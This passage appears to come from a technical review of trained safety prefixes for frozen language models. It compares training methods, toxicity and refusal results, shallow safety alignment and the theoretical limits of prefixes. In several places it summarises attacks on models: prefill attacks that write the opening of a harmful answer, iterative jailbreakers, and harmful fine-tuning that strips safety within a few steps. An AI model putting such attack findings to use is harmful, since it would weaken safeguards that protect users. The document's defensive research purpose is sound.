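| PPO | A high guard score, minus a penalty for moving away from an anchor model | 75.0% for the 1B model, 71.5% for the 3B model |
| KL-DiSP and TV-DiSP | Matching the guarded system | Large gains, similar for both |

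Perplexity training is a weak baseline because its loss contains no information about safety. Researchers had used it to repair models damaged by compression. Ordinary supervised training on the guarded system's written outputs, as in the first stage of Arif and colleagues' method, would have been a more informative comparison.

REINFORCE has the patched model write an answer, then makes that answer more likely in proportion to its guard score. It probably did poorly partly because most answers to the training prompts were already safe. TV-DiSP gained only a little over one percentage point on held-out BeaverTails prompts, so there was little room to improve. If nearly every answer gets the same high score, the scores give little information about what to change. REINFORCE also can't reward a refusal until the model happens to write one, whereas the distillation losses include the refusal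 sentence in every example.

PPO is a more elaborate form of reinforcement learning that limits the size of each update and trains a small extra network to predict the reward. The reward here was

g(y) − β · KL( patched model ‖ anchor ).

The penalty is meant to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, but it made training brittle. Alfarra and colleagues first used the base model with its random starting prefix as the anchor. Random vectors distort the model's output, so the penalty held the patched model close to a distorted base model, and moderate values of β stalled training. They then used the base model without a prefix as the anchor, but training still worked only when β was close to zero, which effectively switched the penalty off.

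Part of the reason is probably that the patched model starts far from this anchor, so the penalty is large from the first update. But even with a better start, the reward would be badly balanced, because the anchor penalises the refusals that the prefix should learn. If the base model refuses a certain harmful request one time in a thousand, a model that always refuses it has a KL divergence of at least ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats from the base model. The guard score can rise by at most 1, so always refusing increases the reward only if β is below about 0.14.

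The published PPO gains overstate the improvement over the plain model because they are measured from the model with an untrained prefix. For the 1B model, PPO raises the score from 49.75% to 75%, but the plain model already scores 71%, so the gain over it is only four points. However, the experiments may understate what PPO can do, because its learning rates for the prefix were at most 0.0000009, more than 600 times smaller than the lowest rate in the distillation experiments. Adam typically moves each number in the prefix by about the learning rate at each update, so a thousand updates would shift it by only about 0.001.

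The size of the distillation gains also depends on the judge. By the ratings of Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger relative of the guard used in training, TV-DiSP improved the 3B model's safety by about 20%. Granite Guardian 8B, a guard from another family, rated 95.75% of the plain 3B model's answers safe and 98.5% of the patched model's, a gain of 2.75 percentage points.

### Whose text to train on

For training text, Arif and colleagues used the reference model's answers, TV-DiSP and KL-DiSP use the base model's, and REINFORCE and PPO use the patched model's own.

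Training on the base model's text saves compute because neither the base model nor the guard changes during training, and one could generate and score all the answers once in advance. But the patched model may produce text unlike the training data. For example, it might start to answer a harmful request with "Sure, here is how". The TV-DiSP data contain complete answers from the base model and complete refusals, but no refusals that begin with those words, so the prefix isn't trained to make the model switch to a refusal after it has started to comply.

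This problem affects any model that learns only from text it didn't write. If a model has a 1% chance at each token of straying from the kind of text it was trained on, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 tokens. Once it strays, it is continuing text that it wasn't trained to continue.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text while the teacher supplies the target probabilities. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, set out the two versions side by side. Both minimise

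(1/|y|) Σₜ KL( teacher(· | c, x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ student(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ),

where |y| is the length of the answer and c is extra information that only the teacher sees, such as an instruction. In the off-policy version the teacher writes y, and in the on-policy version the student does. Nothing else changes.

They used both versions to train LoRA adapters that help a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model translate logic puzzles into formal notation. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and no extra information, on-policy training raised accuracy from 58.7% to 62.3% on one dataset, from 73.5% to 79.8% on another and from 90.1% to 93.9% on a third. When the teacher also saw the correct translations, off-policy training reached 68.4% on the first dataset, compared with 66.0% for on-policy training. This is encouraging for prefixes, since the benefit usually appears even when training changes only a small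 added component, though logic puzzles are very different from refusals.

Many on-policy methods also reverse the KL divergence, measuring KL(student ‖ teacher), and this choice affects safety. For the earlier reference, which refuses 90% of the time, a copy that refuses 60% of the time has a reverse KL divergence of 0.31, and one that refuses 99.9% of the time has a divergence of 0.10. The usual direction gives the 60% copy the lower divergence. Reverse KL only lightly penalises a student for dropping the teacher's less common behaviour, which here is the occasional answer.

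### On-policy distillation for safety in 2026

Several research groups applied on-policy distillation to safety during 2026, but they changed the model itself instead of adding a prefix.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy context distillation (OPCD). The student answers without the written prompt, and training minimises the reverse KL divergence from a teacher that has it. One experiment used a safety prompt, but the task was to classify hateful text, not refuse harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 70.7% without the prompt, 75.3% with it, 77.2% after off-policy distillation and 79.6% after OPCD. On Llama-3.2-3B, OPCD was no better than the off-policy method (83.1% against 83.3%).

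OPSA, the method in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the purpose of a safety prefix. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the student that gets an instruction to be safe before harmful requests and an instruction to be helpful before harmless ones. Fu, Yu and colleagues chose the safety instruction from 30 candidates by counting how often each turned the model's unsafe answers into safe ones. They compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, an off-policy method that trains a model on its own filtered answers. Across five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, OPSA scored on average 4.0 points higher on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning tests.

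Those gains can't all be credited to the source of the text. ThinkSafe trains on single sampled tokens, while OPSA uses the teacher's full distribution at every position, and OPSA's safety instruction came from a special search. The results also varied between models. Qwen3-1.7B refused 11.9% of harmless requests when trained with OPSA, compared with 4.6% with ThinkSafe.

Some attacks write the first words of a harmful answer for the model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time against ThinkSafe and 3.6% of the time against OPSA. OPSA had the lower rate on all five models. This fits the idea that training a model on its own text teaches it to correct itself after a bad start. Against an attacker that repeatedly revises its request, however, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

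In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by adding a refusal direction to the base model's activations. This teacher refuses almost everything, including the question "Who is Larry Page?". To keep the student from refusing harmless requests too, they trained it on 100 requests, all harmful, and applied the reverse KL loss only to 50 tokens associated with refusing. The average attack success rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48% on Qwen2.5-7B but only from 3.75% to 3.54% on Llama-3-8B. General ability hardly changed on either model.

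On-policy training has its own weakness, because the teacher gives poor guidance when it cannot bring a student's unsafe answer back to safety. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had teachers finish unsafe answers that students had begun, using reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. The longer the student's text, the less often the teacher could make the answer safe. The researchers therefore limited training answers to 128 tokens at first and allowed longer ones once the teacher could make at least 75% of them safe. On Qwen3-1.7B, this schedule gave an average defence rate of 86.1%, compared with 82.8% for a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens.

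Studies disagree on which direction of the KL divergence works better. Li and colleagues found that reverse KL preserved mathematics and coding ability better, while in the EOPSA experiments forward KL gave better results for both safety and reasoning. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that plain on-policy distillation can collapse in safety training, because the pressure to avoid unsafe text also damages the model's expressiveness. But *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares on-policy and off-policy distillation using a teacher that learned safety during pretraining, and finds that the on-policy student kept its safety better through later training on mathematics. The off-policy student could end up less robust than a model with ordinary safety training.

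| Work | Teacher | What training changes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Model reading a written prompt | The model's weights | Classifying hateful text, among others |
| Fu and colleagues | Frozen copy reading a safety or helpfulness instruction | All the model's weights | Refusing harmful requests |
| Li and colleagues | Base model with a refusal direction added | The model itself, with no adapter described | Refusing harmful requests |
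| Liu, Sun and colleagues | Frozen copy reading a refusal instruction | The model itself, with no adapter described | Refusing harmful requests |
| Yu and colleagues | Larger model, with or without extra information | LoRA adapters | Translating logic puzzles |

### Could a safety prefix learn on-policy?

No published study seems to have used on-policy distillation to train a safety prefix. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) combines soft prompts with on-policy distillation, but it uses the soft prompt to turn the frozen base model into a teacher, and the student learns to match that teacher without the prompt.

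The easiest version to try would be OPSA with frozen weights and a trainable prefix. The teacher would be the base model reading a written safety instruction, so for any single instruction there would be a prefix that matches the teacher exactly. But OPSA uses different instructions for harmful and harmless requests, so a single prefix would have to produce both behaviours.

A guarded system is harder to distill from because the guard scores only finished answers, while on-policy distillation needs a target for each next token while the answer is still unfinished. The formula for R defines such a target. Once an ordinary answer is under way, the guarded system's probability for the next token is proportional to the base model's probability multiplied by the average guard score of the answers that could follow. Suppose the patched model has written "Sure, here is how", and the base model would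 continue with instructions 90% of the time and a warning 10% of the time. If those continuations have average guard scores of 0.05 and 0.5, the target probabilities are 47% for instructions and 53% for a warning. But estimating the average scores requires finishing many answers at every step or training another network to predict them.

Scoring whole answers avoids that problem. For an ordinary answer, log R(y | x) = log B(y | x) + log g(y), so minimising the reverse KL divergence from the guarded system means maximising log g(y) with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This is close to the PPO reward with β = 1. The important difference is in how the two objectives treat refusals. If the guard blocks 99% of the base model's answers to a request, the penalty for always refusing is ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats when the guarded system is the anchor, compared with 6.9 nats in the earlier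 example. Making the guarded system the anchor in the PPO experiment would therefore have turned it into on-policy distillation of that system, and would have removed much of the conflict that forced β towards zero.

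## The case that a very small prefix is enough

Safety training leaves nearly all of a model's knowledge and skills unchanged. On a harmful request, the models before and after this training may differ mainly in whether the answer opens with an apology or with the first step of the instructions. If so, a safety fix needs to store very little, because it only has to push the frozen model towards the apology, and that model can write the rest. Arif and colleagues argue that adding 0.003% to a model's parameters can bring its safety close to that of a much more expensively trained reference. Alfarra and colleagues conclude that a hundred trained vectors are the best way to make a small model on a phone safer.

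### Toxic text

For their main toxicity test, Arif and colleagues used the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text openings for a model to continue. They trained on 90% of the subset and kept 120 openings for testing. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every opening, and the Perspective API scored their toxicity. The toxic rate is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. Maximum toxicity is the highest score among an opening's 25 continuations, averaged over all openings.

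They compared four configurations for each of three models: the base model alone, the base model with a one-sentence written safety instruction, the base model with a fifty-vector patch, and the reference model. The reference models were detoxified versions of the same three models, which another research group had already released. Each cell gives the toxic rate followed by the maximum toxicity.

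| Base model | Alone | With written sentence | Patched | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2%, 0.87 | 83.1%, 0.81 | 12.5%, 0.23 | 46.7%, 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3%, 0.86 | 89.1%, 0.72 | 45.8%, 0.47 | 35.8%, 0.39 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7%, 0.87 | 90.3%, 0.78 | 12.5%, 0.19 | 16.7%, 0.27 |

The toxic rate is a strict measure, because an opening counts as a failure if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If all openings were equally likely to produce toxic continuations, the Llama-2-7B figures would mean that the patch cut the share of toxic continuations from about 18% to about 0.5%.

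The patch did worst on Llama-3-8B, where almost half the prompts still led to toxic text. Perplexity on that model rose from 8.0 to 14.4, compared with 9.5 for the reference. On the other two models it rose by 25% and 38%, so the claim that patches preserve fluency is a little overstated.

Arif and colleagues then ran patches trained on RealToxicityPrompts on ATTAQ, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harmful output. The toxic rates were:

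| Base model | Alone | Patched | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.2% | 5.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.8% | 17.5% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 75.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |

This is stronger evidence than the first test, because the patches could not have learned the peculiarities of ATTAQ. But the patch that gave Aya-23-8B its perfect score also raised a measure of repetitiveness from 0.137 to 0.237 and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 49.4% to 44.0%. On the two Llama models, MMLU accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

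The reference doesn't have to come from the same family as the base model. In tests with five continuations per opening, a Llama-2-7B patch had a toxic rate of 18.3% when it learned from the detoxified Llama-2-7B, 8.3% from Aya-23 and 5.0% from Llama-3. Patches of the same size also reduced gender bias, cutting the share of sentences containing gendered words from about 30% to 1% or less on three models.

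### Harmful requests

For the refusal experiment, Arif and colleagues made their base models unsafe on purpose. They fine-tuned Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ordinary instructions, which left the models willing to comply with most harmful requests. To make the references, they fine-tuned models on refusals instead. They then gave every configuration 320 requests from HarmBench and had Llama Guard 3 judge the answers. The attack success rates were:

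| Base model | Alone | With written sentence | Patched | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With no failures in 320 requests, the true failure rate on requests of this kind is probably below 1%, though it may not be zero. In the separate comparison of starting values, the Mistral-7B patch had a safety rate of 0.98, or an attack success rate of about 2%.

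Some of the perplexities in these results look wrong. For all three models, the patched model and the reference have the same perplexity to four decimal places (9.0158 for Gemma2-9B, for example). Both sampled their answers at random, and the published examples differ by a few words, so such exact agreement is very unlikely. Someone probably copied one set of perplexities into the wrong rows. The attack success rates may well be right, but an independent replication would be valuable.

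### Small models on a phone

Alfarra and colleagues tested a prefix of a hundred vectors on four models whose weights were compressed to 4 bits, as they would be on a phone. They trained the prefix on BeaverTails, whose prompts are unlike the adversarial requests in HarmBench, and the safety score on HarmBench still rose for all four models. The gain was about 20% for Gemma2-2B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. Training on 5,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, also helped every model, but by less.

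Granite Guardian's ratings showed only a small gain for the 3B model. For the 1B Llama model, it rated 31 of 400 answers unsafe without the prefix and 7 with it. By these ratings, the prefix removed most of the 1B model's failures, though there were few to begin with.

The stronger part of the Qualcomm case concerns compute. The table shows how many billions of arithmetic operations each model needs per generated token, with 512 tokens of context, and how many more the prefix or the guard adds.

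| Base model | Model alone | Added by prefix | Added by guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 2.15 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.84 | 0.26 | 2.44 |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.55 | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| Llama 3 3B | 6.24 | 0.56 | 2.44 |

The prefix adds less than a tenth in every case, while the guard adds about the same amount whatever the size of the model it checks. The difference in memory is greater, since the prefix needs less than 1% extra and a 1-billion-parameter guard needs between 30% and 100%. On a phone without room for a second model, the practical alternative to the prefix may be no guard.

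### Training and delivery

Arif and colleagues trained the Llama-2-7B toxicity patch on 1,079 examples in about 1.7 GPU-hours. Training its reference model took 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text and about 96 GPU-hours. They present this as a 56-fold saving, but a patch needs a trained reference to copy, so the saving applies only to further models patched with the same reference. The 1,079 examples also required generating 53,950 answers, 25 per prompt from each of two models.

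At 100 megabits per second, the 4.71 MB patch file downloads in under a second, and the whole model takes about 19 minutes. Most of the patch file's size is unexplained. A file with only the trained parameters would be less than 1 MB, about a sixth of the size, which would slightly strengthen the case for patches.

Arif and colleagues also calculate that a patch would be 28,321 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model. They reuse the 4.71 MB figure, although the vectors for Llama-2-70B would be twice as long. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether fifty vectors would work on a 70-billion-parameter model.

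At run time, the patch slowed Llama-2-7B by 2.5%, whereas a rank-1 LoRA adapter slowed it by 22.5%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA, because merging the adapter into the weights removes the delay. The patch takes up more working memory than its file size, because attention stores a key and a value for each of the fifty positions in all 32 layers. At 16 bits per number, this takes about 26 MB, which is only 0.2% of the memory used by the model's weights.

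### Why so little might be enough

The best explanation for the refusal results is that safety training changes little beyond a model's first few output tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave models 330 harmful instructions, and the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

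They then took pretrained models with no safety training and forced their answers to start with a refusal. The models were free to write whatever they liked after that. The share of harmful answers fell sharply:

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
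| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

After pretraining alone, these models usually continue a refusal once it has begun. Suppose a prefix made Llama-2-7B open with "I apologize, but I cannot" on 95% of harmful requests and did nothing else. With that opening, 2.1% of answers are harmful, compared with 68.6% without it, so the overall share would fall to 0.95 × 2.1 + 0.05 × 68.6 ≈ 5.4%. Controlling about half a dozen tokens would therefore provide most of the benefit of safety training.

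Arif and colleagues' patches probably do a little more than supply the first words of a response. Even if the opening appeared every time, a failure rate of 2.1% would mean about seven failures in 320 requests, and they found none. However, the models, requests and judges all differed between the two studies.

A small change can also undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of its responses.

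#### Measuring the difference token by token

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far safety training moves Llama-3.1-8B at each position of an answer to a harmful request. The KL divergence from the pretrained model was about 1.8 nats at the start and about 0.5 nats by the twentieth token.

That is a large drop per token, but answers are long. If the divergence stayed at 0.5 nats for another 300 tokens, those tokens would contribute 150 nats, compared with about nine from the first five. Most of the total difference between the two models could therefore come after the opening. The argument still seems to hold because of the kind of token involved. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the pretrained model still favoured were mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. A prefix that ignored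 them would be a poor copy of the safety-trained model but might still be almost as safe.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for the pattern. The paper calls a model autoregressively consistent if it reliably continues a refusal once it has started one. In such a model, training has little effect on later tokens because their probabilities are already close to the target. Suppose the base model gives the first refusal token a probability of 0.02 and each later token 0.99, given the tokens before it. The error signal in supervised training is proportional to one minus the correct token's probability, so it is 98 times as large at the first token as at each later one. The paper's theorem concerns training a model's weights, but this error signal would be just as uneven when training a prefix.

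Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with its safety-trained version on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on average. The top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot" and "but". The researchers then took the version without safety training and added 5 to the score of each of these tokens at every step, which multiplies its odds against any token outside the 50 by about 148.

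| Change to the model | 50 safety tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to each token's score | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block the tokens completely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The percentages are attack success rates on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. The rate fell to 0.5% without any change to the network. But the result doesn't show that the model still wrote sensible text or would still answer harmless questions. A constant push towards "I" and "cannot" might well make the model refuse every request, so a useful prefix has to make the push depend on the request.

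The prefix's vectors are the same for every request, but their effect can differ because every layer processes them together with the request. The frozen model may already represent the difference between a request for a soup recipe and one for a bomb recipe, in which case the prefix only has to connect that difference to refusing. However, *HiRoute* (2026) argues that methods with one global safety prompt struggle to adapt to the particular risks in each input, and its own system assembles a different prompt for each request.

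#### A guarded system is an especially easy target

The guarded system in the Qualcomm work differs from its base model in an even simpler way. Suppose the guard gives every possible answer to a request a score of 0.1. The system then refuses 90% of the time and otherwise answers by sampling each token with exactly the base model's probabilities. To copy the system on that request, a prefix has to make the model give one fixed refusal sentence 90% of the time. The task gets harder when some answers to the same request are safe and others aren't, because they may not differ until late in the text.

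#### Where the explanation is weaker

Other measurements show less concentration. In the EOPSA experiments, safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of the tokens on which student and teacher differed most, and they accounted for 48.3% of the KL divergence. Safety-related tokens therefore contributed about 2.3 times as much per token as the rest, but more than half of the divergence came from tokens with no obvious connection to safety.

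The pattern also depends on how the safer model learned to be safe. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to work through safety questions before answering. Their measured KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers on safety data and low on general data. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request and then a decision. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. A prefix would have to learn more than an opening phrase to reproduce either behaviour. The reference models in the refusal experiment learned from plain refusals, which probably made them easy to copy.

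Shallow alignment also explains the toxicity results poorly, because a model continuing a text opening doesn't begin with a refusal and can turn toxic at any point. The prefix presumably changes the tone or subject of the whole continuation, much as a preceding paragraph would. Measuring the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models at each token would show whether it does.

Work outside refusals gives some evidence that small changes can have large effects. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning achieved. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes an even smaller adapter, TinyLoRA, which can share one trained number across the whole network. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Safety at One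 Shot*, used a single safety training example to restore the safety of models that harmful fine-tuning had damaged. They attribute this to the low rank of the safety gradient, meaning that the useful changes to the weights lie in only a few directions. All three results concern changes to weights, so they are better evidence that a small fix can work than that it can be put in the prompt.

### Would a better written prompt do as well?

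Arif and colleagues compared their patches with a single short sentence, which is a weak baseline because companies that deploy chat models often use much longer instructions. In the refusal experiment, one sentence cut Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 68.0% to 28.1%, and a page of instructions might have cut it much further.

A student's experiment for a university course on AI alignment suggests that a very small prefix may be enough. It used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with little safety-specific training and tested three system prompts, alone and in combination: a few sentences, a list of eight principles and thirty lines of detailed rules. With suitable prompts, the model's refusal rate on toxic requests came within 5% of that of RealSafe-R1-8B, a comparable model with extra safety training. The prompted model also refused about half as many harmless requests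 as RealSafe-R1-8B on a difficult set, and between a fifth and a tenth as many on an easier one.

The experiment was small, with three runs of 400 refusal prompts each, and the two models were built on different base models. RealSafe was also easy to beat on harmless requests, since it refused 98–100% of the difficult ones. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the whole gap between one sentence and a trained patch to the training.

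The toxicity baseline is unfair for a different reason. It relies on an instruction, but Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B were plain pretrained models here, and such models often treat an instruction as more text to continue. The fourteen sample conversations that Anthropic's researchers used in 2021 would have been a fairer choice, because they give a pretrained model examples of the desired behaviour.

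The published figures for the written sentence are also unreliable. They are identical in the comparisons with five and 25 continuations per opening, including the perplexity, so at least one table reuses figures from the other. They also can't come from 120 openings, because 83.1% of 120 is 99.7, which isn't a whole number. If the figures belong with five continuations, the toxic rate was higher with the written sentence than without it on two of the three models: 89.1% against 85.8% on Llama-3-8B, and 90.3% against 88.3% on Aya-23-8B.

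Alfarra and colleagues compared their prefixes with other training methods and other trained components, but not with a written prompt. This gap is more serious in their case because their models were all instruction-tuned and a system prompt would have needed no training.

If a written prompt worked well, that would support part of the view that a small prefix is enough, since a written prompt also acts only through the input. But it would change what the trained vectors add. Thirty lines of rules take up several hundred tokens of context on every request, while fifty vectors take up fifty. A fair test would compare the trained prefix with the best written prompt of any length and the best one of about fifty tokens. If the trained prefix only matched the long prompt, its advantage would be compression, which is still useful on a phone.

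### Three toxic rates for the Llama-2 patch

Arif and colleagues report three different toxic rates for Llama-2-7B with a toxicity patch: 12.5% in the main results, 18.3% in the test of general knowledge and 43% in an experiment on combining patches. All three come from 120 openings in RealToxicityPrompts. The 18.3% figure uses five continuations per opening, and the other two use 25.

More continuations give a model more chances to fail. An opening that draws something toxic 5% of the time has a 23% chance of doing so within five continuations and a 72% chance within 25. The toxic rate should therefore rise with the number of continuations, and in eight cases out of nine it does:

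| Model | Five continuations | 25 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, alone | 92.5% | 99.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, patched | 18.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, reference | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, alone | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, patched | 23.3% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, reference | 17.5% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B, alone | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| Aya-23-8B, patched | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Aya-23-8B, reference | 7.5% | 16.7% |

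The patched Llama-2-7B is the exception, with a rate of 18.3% at five continuations and a headline figure of 12.5% at 25. The two models with the most similar rates at five continuations, the Llama-3-8B reference (17.5%) and the patched Llama-3-8B (23.3%), rise to 35.8% and 45.8% at 25. The patched Llama-2-7B should therefore score about 40% at 25, which is much closer to the 43% figure than to the headline figure.

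The test set-ups can explain the difference between 18.3% and 43%, but not the difference between 12.5% and 43%, because those two rates nominally come from the same test. Chance can't explain that second difference either, since the rates correspond to 15 and about 52 openings out of 120. Most likely, Arif and colleagues trained more than one toxicity patch. Text from the patch with the 43% rate had a perplexity of 8.1, compared with about 10.8 for the text behind the other two rates, and perplexity shouldn't depend much on how many continuations a model writes.

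If training can produce patches this different, the 12.5% result may be better than typical. Even at 43%, a patch of fifty vectors would have cut Llama-2-7B's toxic rate by more than half and brought it level with a reference that took 56 times as much computation to train. The main results suggest that the patch is much safer than that reference, but at 43% it would not be. Training ten patches with different random seeds would take about 17 GPU-hours, and testing them all with 25 continuations would show which figure is typical.

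## The case that a prefix can only call up behaviour the model already has

The explanation for the refusal results assumes that the frozen model can already write refusals. Some theorists argue that a prefix can select or combine behaviours the model learned in pretraining but can't add new ones. If they are right, a safety prefix can do only what the base model's existing skills allow, however long it is trained.

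### What a prefix does in one attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, start from the arithmetic of attention. For each position i in the text, an attention layer computes a score sᵢⱼ for every position j that i can use. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ),

and outputs a weighted average of the positions' value vectors, tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

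A trained vector placed in front of the text gets a score of its own, sᵢ₀. This adds exp(sᵢ₀) to the denominator but leaves the other numerators alone. If aᵢ is the weight that position i now gives to the prefix, then

new weight on position j = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

new output = aᵢ v₀ + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ

Suppose a word's attention is split 50%, 30% and 20% across three words of the request, and the prefix takes half of the total. The three shares become 25%, 15% and 10%, and the output moves halfway from its old value towards v₀. The shares stay in the same proportion, so no prefix can make the third word count for more than the first. Training the layer's weights can reverse that order because it changes the scores that determine the shares.

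*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* had already analysed prefixes in much the same way in 2021, but to compare them with other small add-ons rather than to find their limits. Petrov and colleagues checked their result on the first layer of a LLaMA model and found that the relative weights did stay the same.

With more than one prefix vector, v₀ becomes a weighted average of their value vectors, so fifty vectors could in principle push the output in fifty independent directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the split of attention among the vectors hardly varied with the input, so they pushed the output in nearly the same direction every time.

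Its size, aᵢ, can still vary because it depends partly on the vector at position i. In later layers, that vector may already carry information about whether the request is harmful, so a fixed prefix can affect harmful and harmless requests differently.

### Later layers

The formula compares a layer's output with and without the prefix, assuming the layer receives the same text vectors in both cases. Only the first layer is guaranteed to meet that condition, because the prefix changes the first layer's output and therefore the input to later layers.

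Petrov and colleagues worked out what happens next in a simplified model with nothing between the two attention layers. If μ is the prefix's value vector in the first layer and H is the matrix that the second layer uses to compute scores, the second layer's score between positions i and j is proportional to

aᵢaⱼ μᵀHμ + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ tᵢᵀHμ + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ.

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third term can make the second layer attend more to certain kinds of word, so the relative attention weights can change after all. But only the last term compares the content of the two positions, and it still uses the original H. Training the model's weights can change H, and so change how the layer matches one word against another.

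*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the popular version of the argument. In its experiments on large language models, prefixes changed the attention pattern considerably and still performed badly, so fixed attention doesn't seem to be what limits them. This is consistent with the formula, which *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explicitly restates as holding within one layer. But it means that a single-layer result can't establish that a 32-layer model processes a request the same way with and without a prefix.

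### Tests on sorting and counting

Petrov and colleagues also trained very small transformers on number tasks, where they knew exactly what each model had learned. They mostly used layer-wise prefixes. A layer-wise prefix can do everything an input-level one can, so any limit they found applies to safety prefixes too.

| Pretraining | New target | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after training weights |
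|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% | 85% (all weights) |
| Four tasks, with no sign of which one to do | One of the four tasks | 90–98% | High (all weights) |
| The same four tasks | Sorting in ascending order, then adding 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| The same four tasks | Replacing each number with its count in the list | 0–1% | 92% (rank-1 LoRA) |

The four tasks were sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 and adding 2. Before tuning, the model picked among them roughly at random, and the prefix determined which one it did. The third target was new to the model but combined two things it could already do. The counting task, which turns 3, 1, 3 into 2, 1, 2, needed a skill the model had not learned from any of the four.

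The LoRA adapter in the counting test had exactly as many trainable parameters as a prefix of twelve vectors, and that prefix scored 0%. The number of parameters therefore can't explain the prefix's failure. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that calling up a skill differs from learning one, though a failed training run doesn't prove that no suitable prefix exists.

In the 2023 preprint, Petrov and colleagues called prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and wrote that prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks" requiring new attention patterns. In the published abstract, these phrases became "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to". The softer wording better fits the evidence, which is a proof about single layers and experiments on toy models.

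### The prompt as evidence

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without looking inside the network. It considers a model trained to predict the next token in sequences that each come from a randomly chosen source. The ideal model starts with a probability for each source, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it reads, and uses them to predict the next token. A prompt is extra evidence about the source, so it can shift probability among the sources the model has learned, but it can't change how the model updates on evidence.

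Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with coin tosses. They trained a transformer with one attention layer on sequences of 100 tosses. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor for such data is Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses.

#### One coin

The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The right prediction is always 0.2, whatever the last few tosses were.

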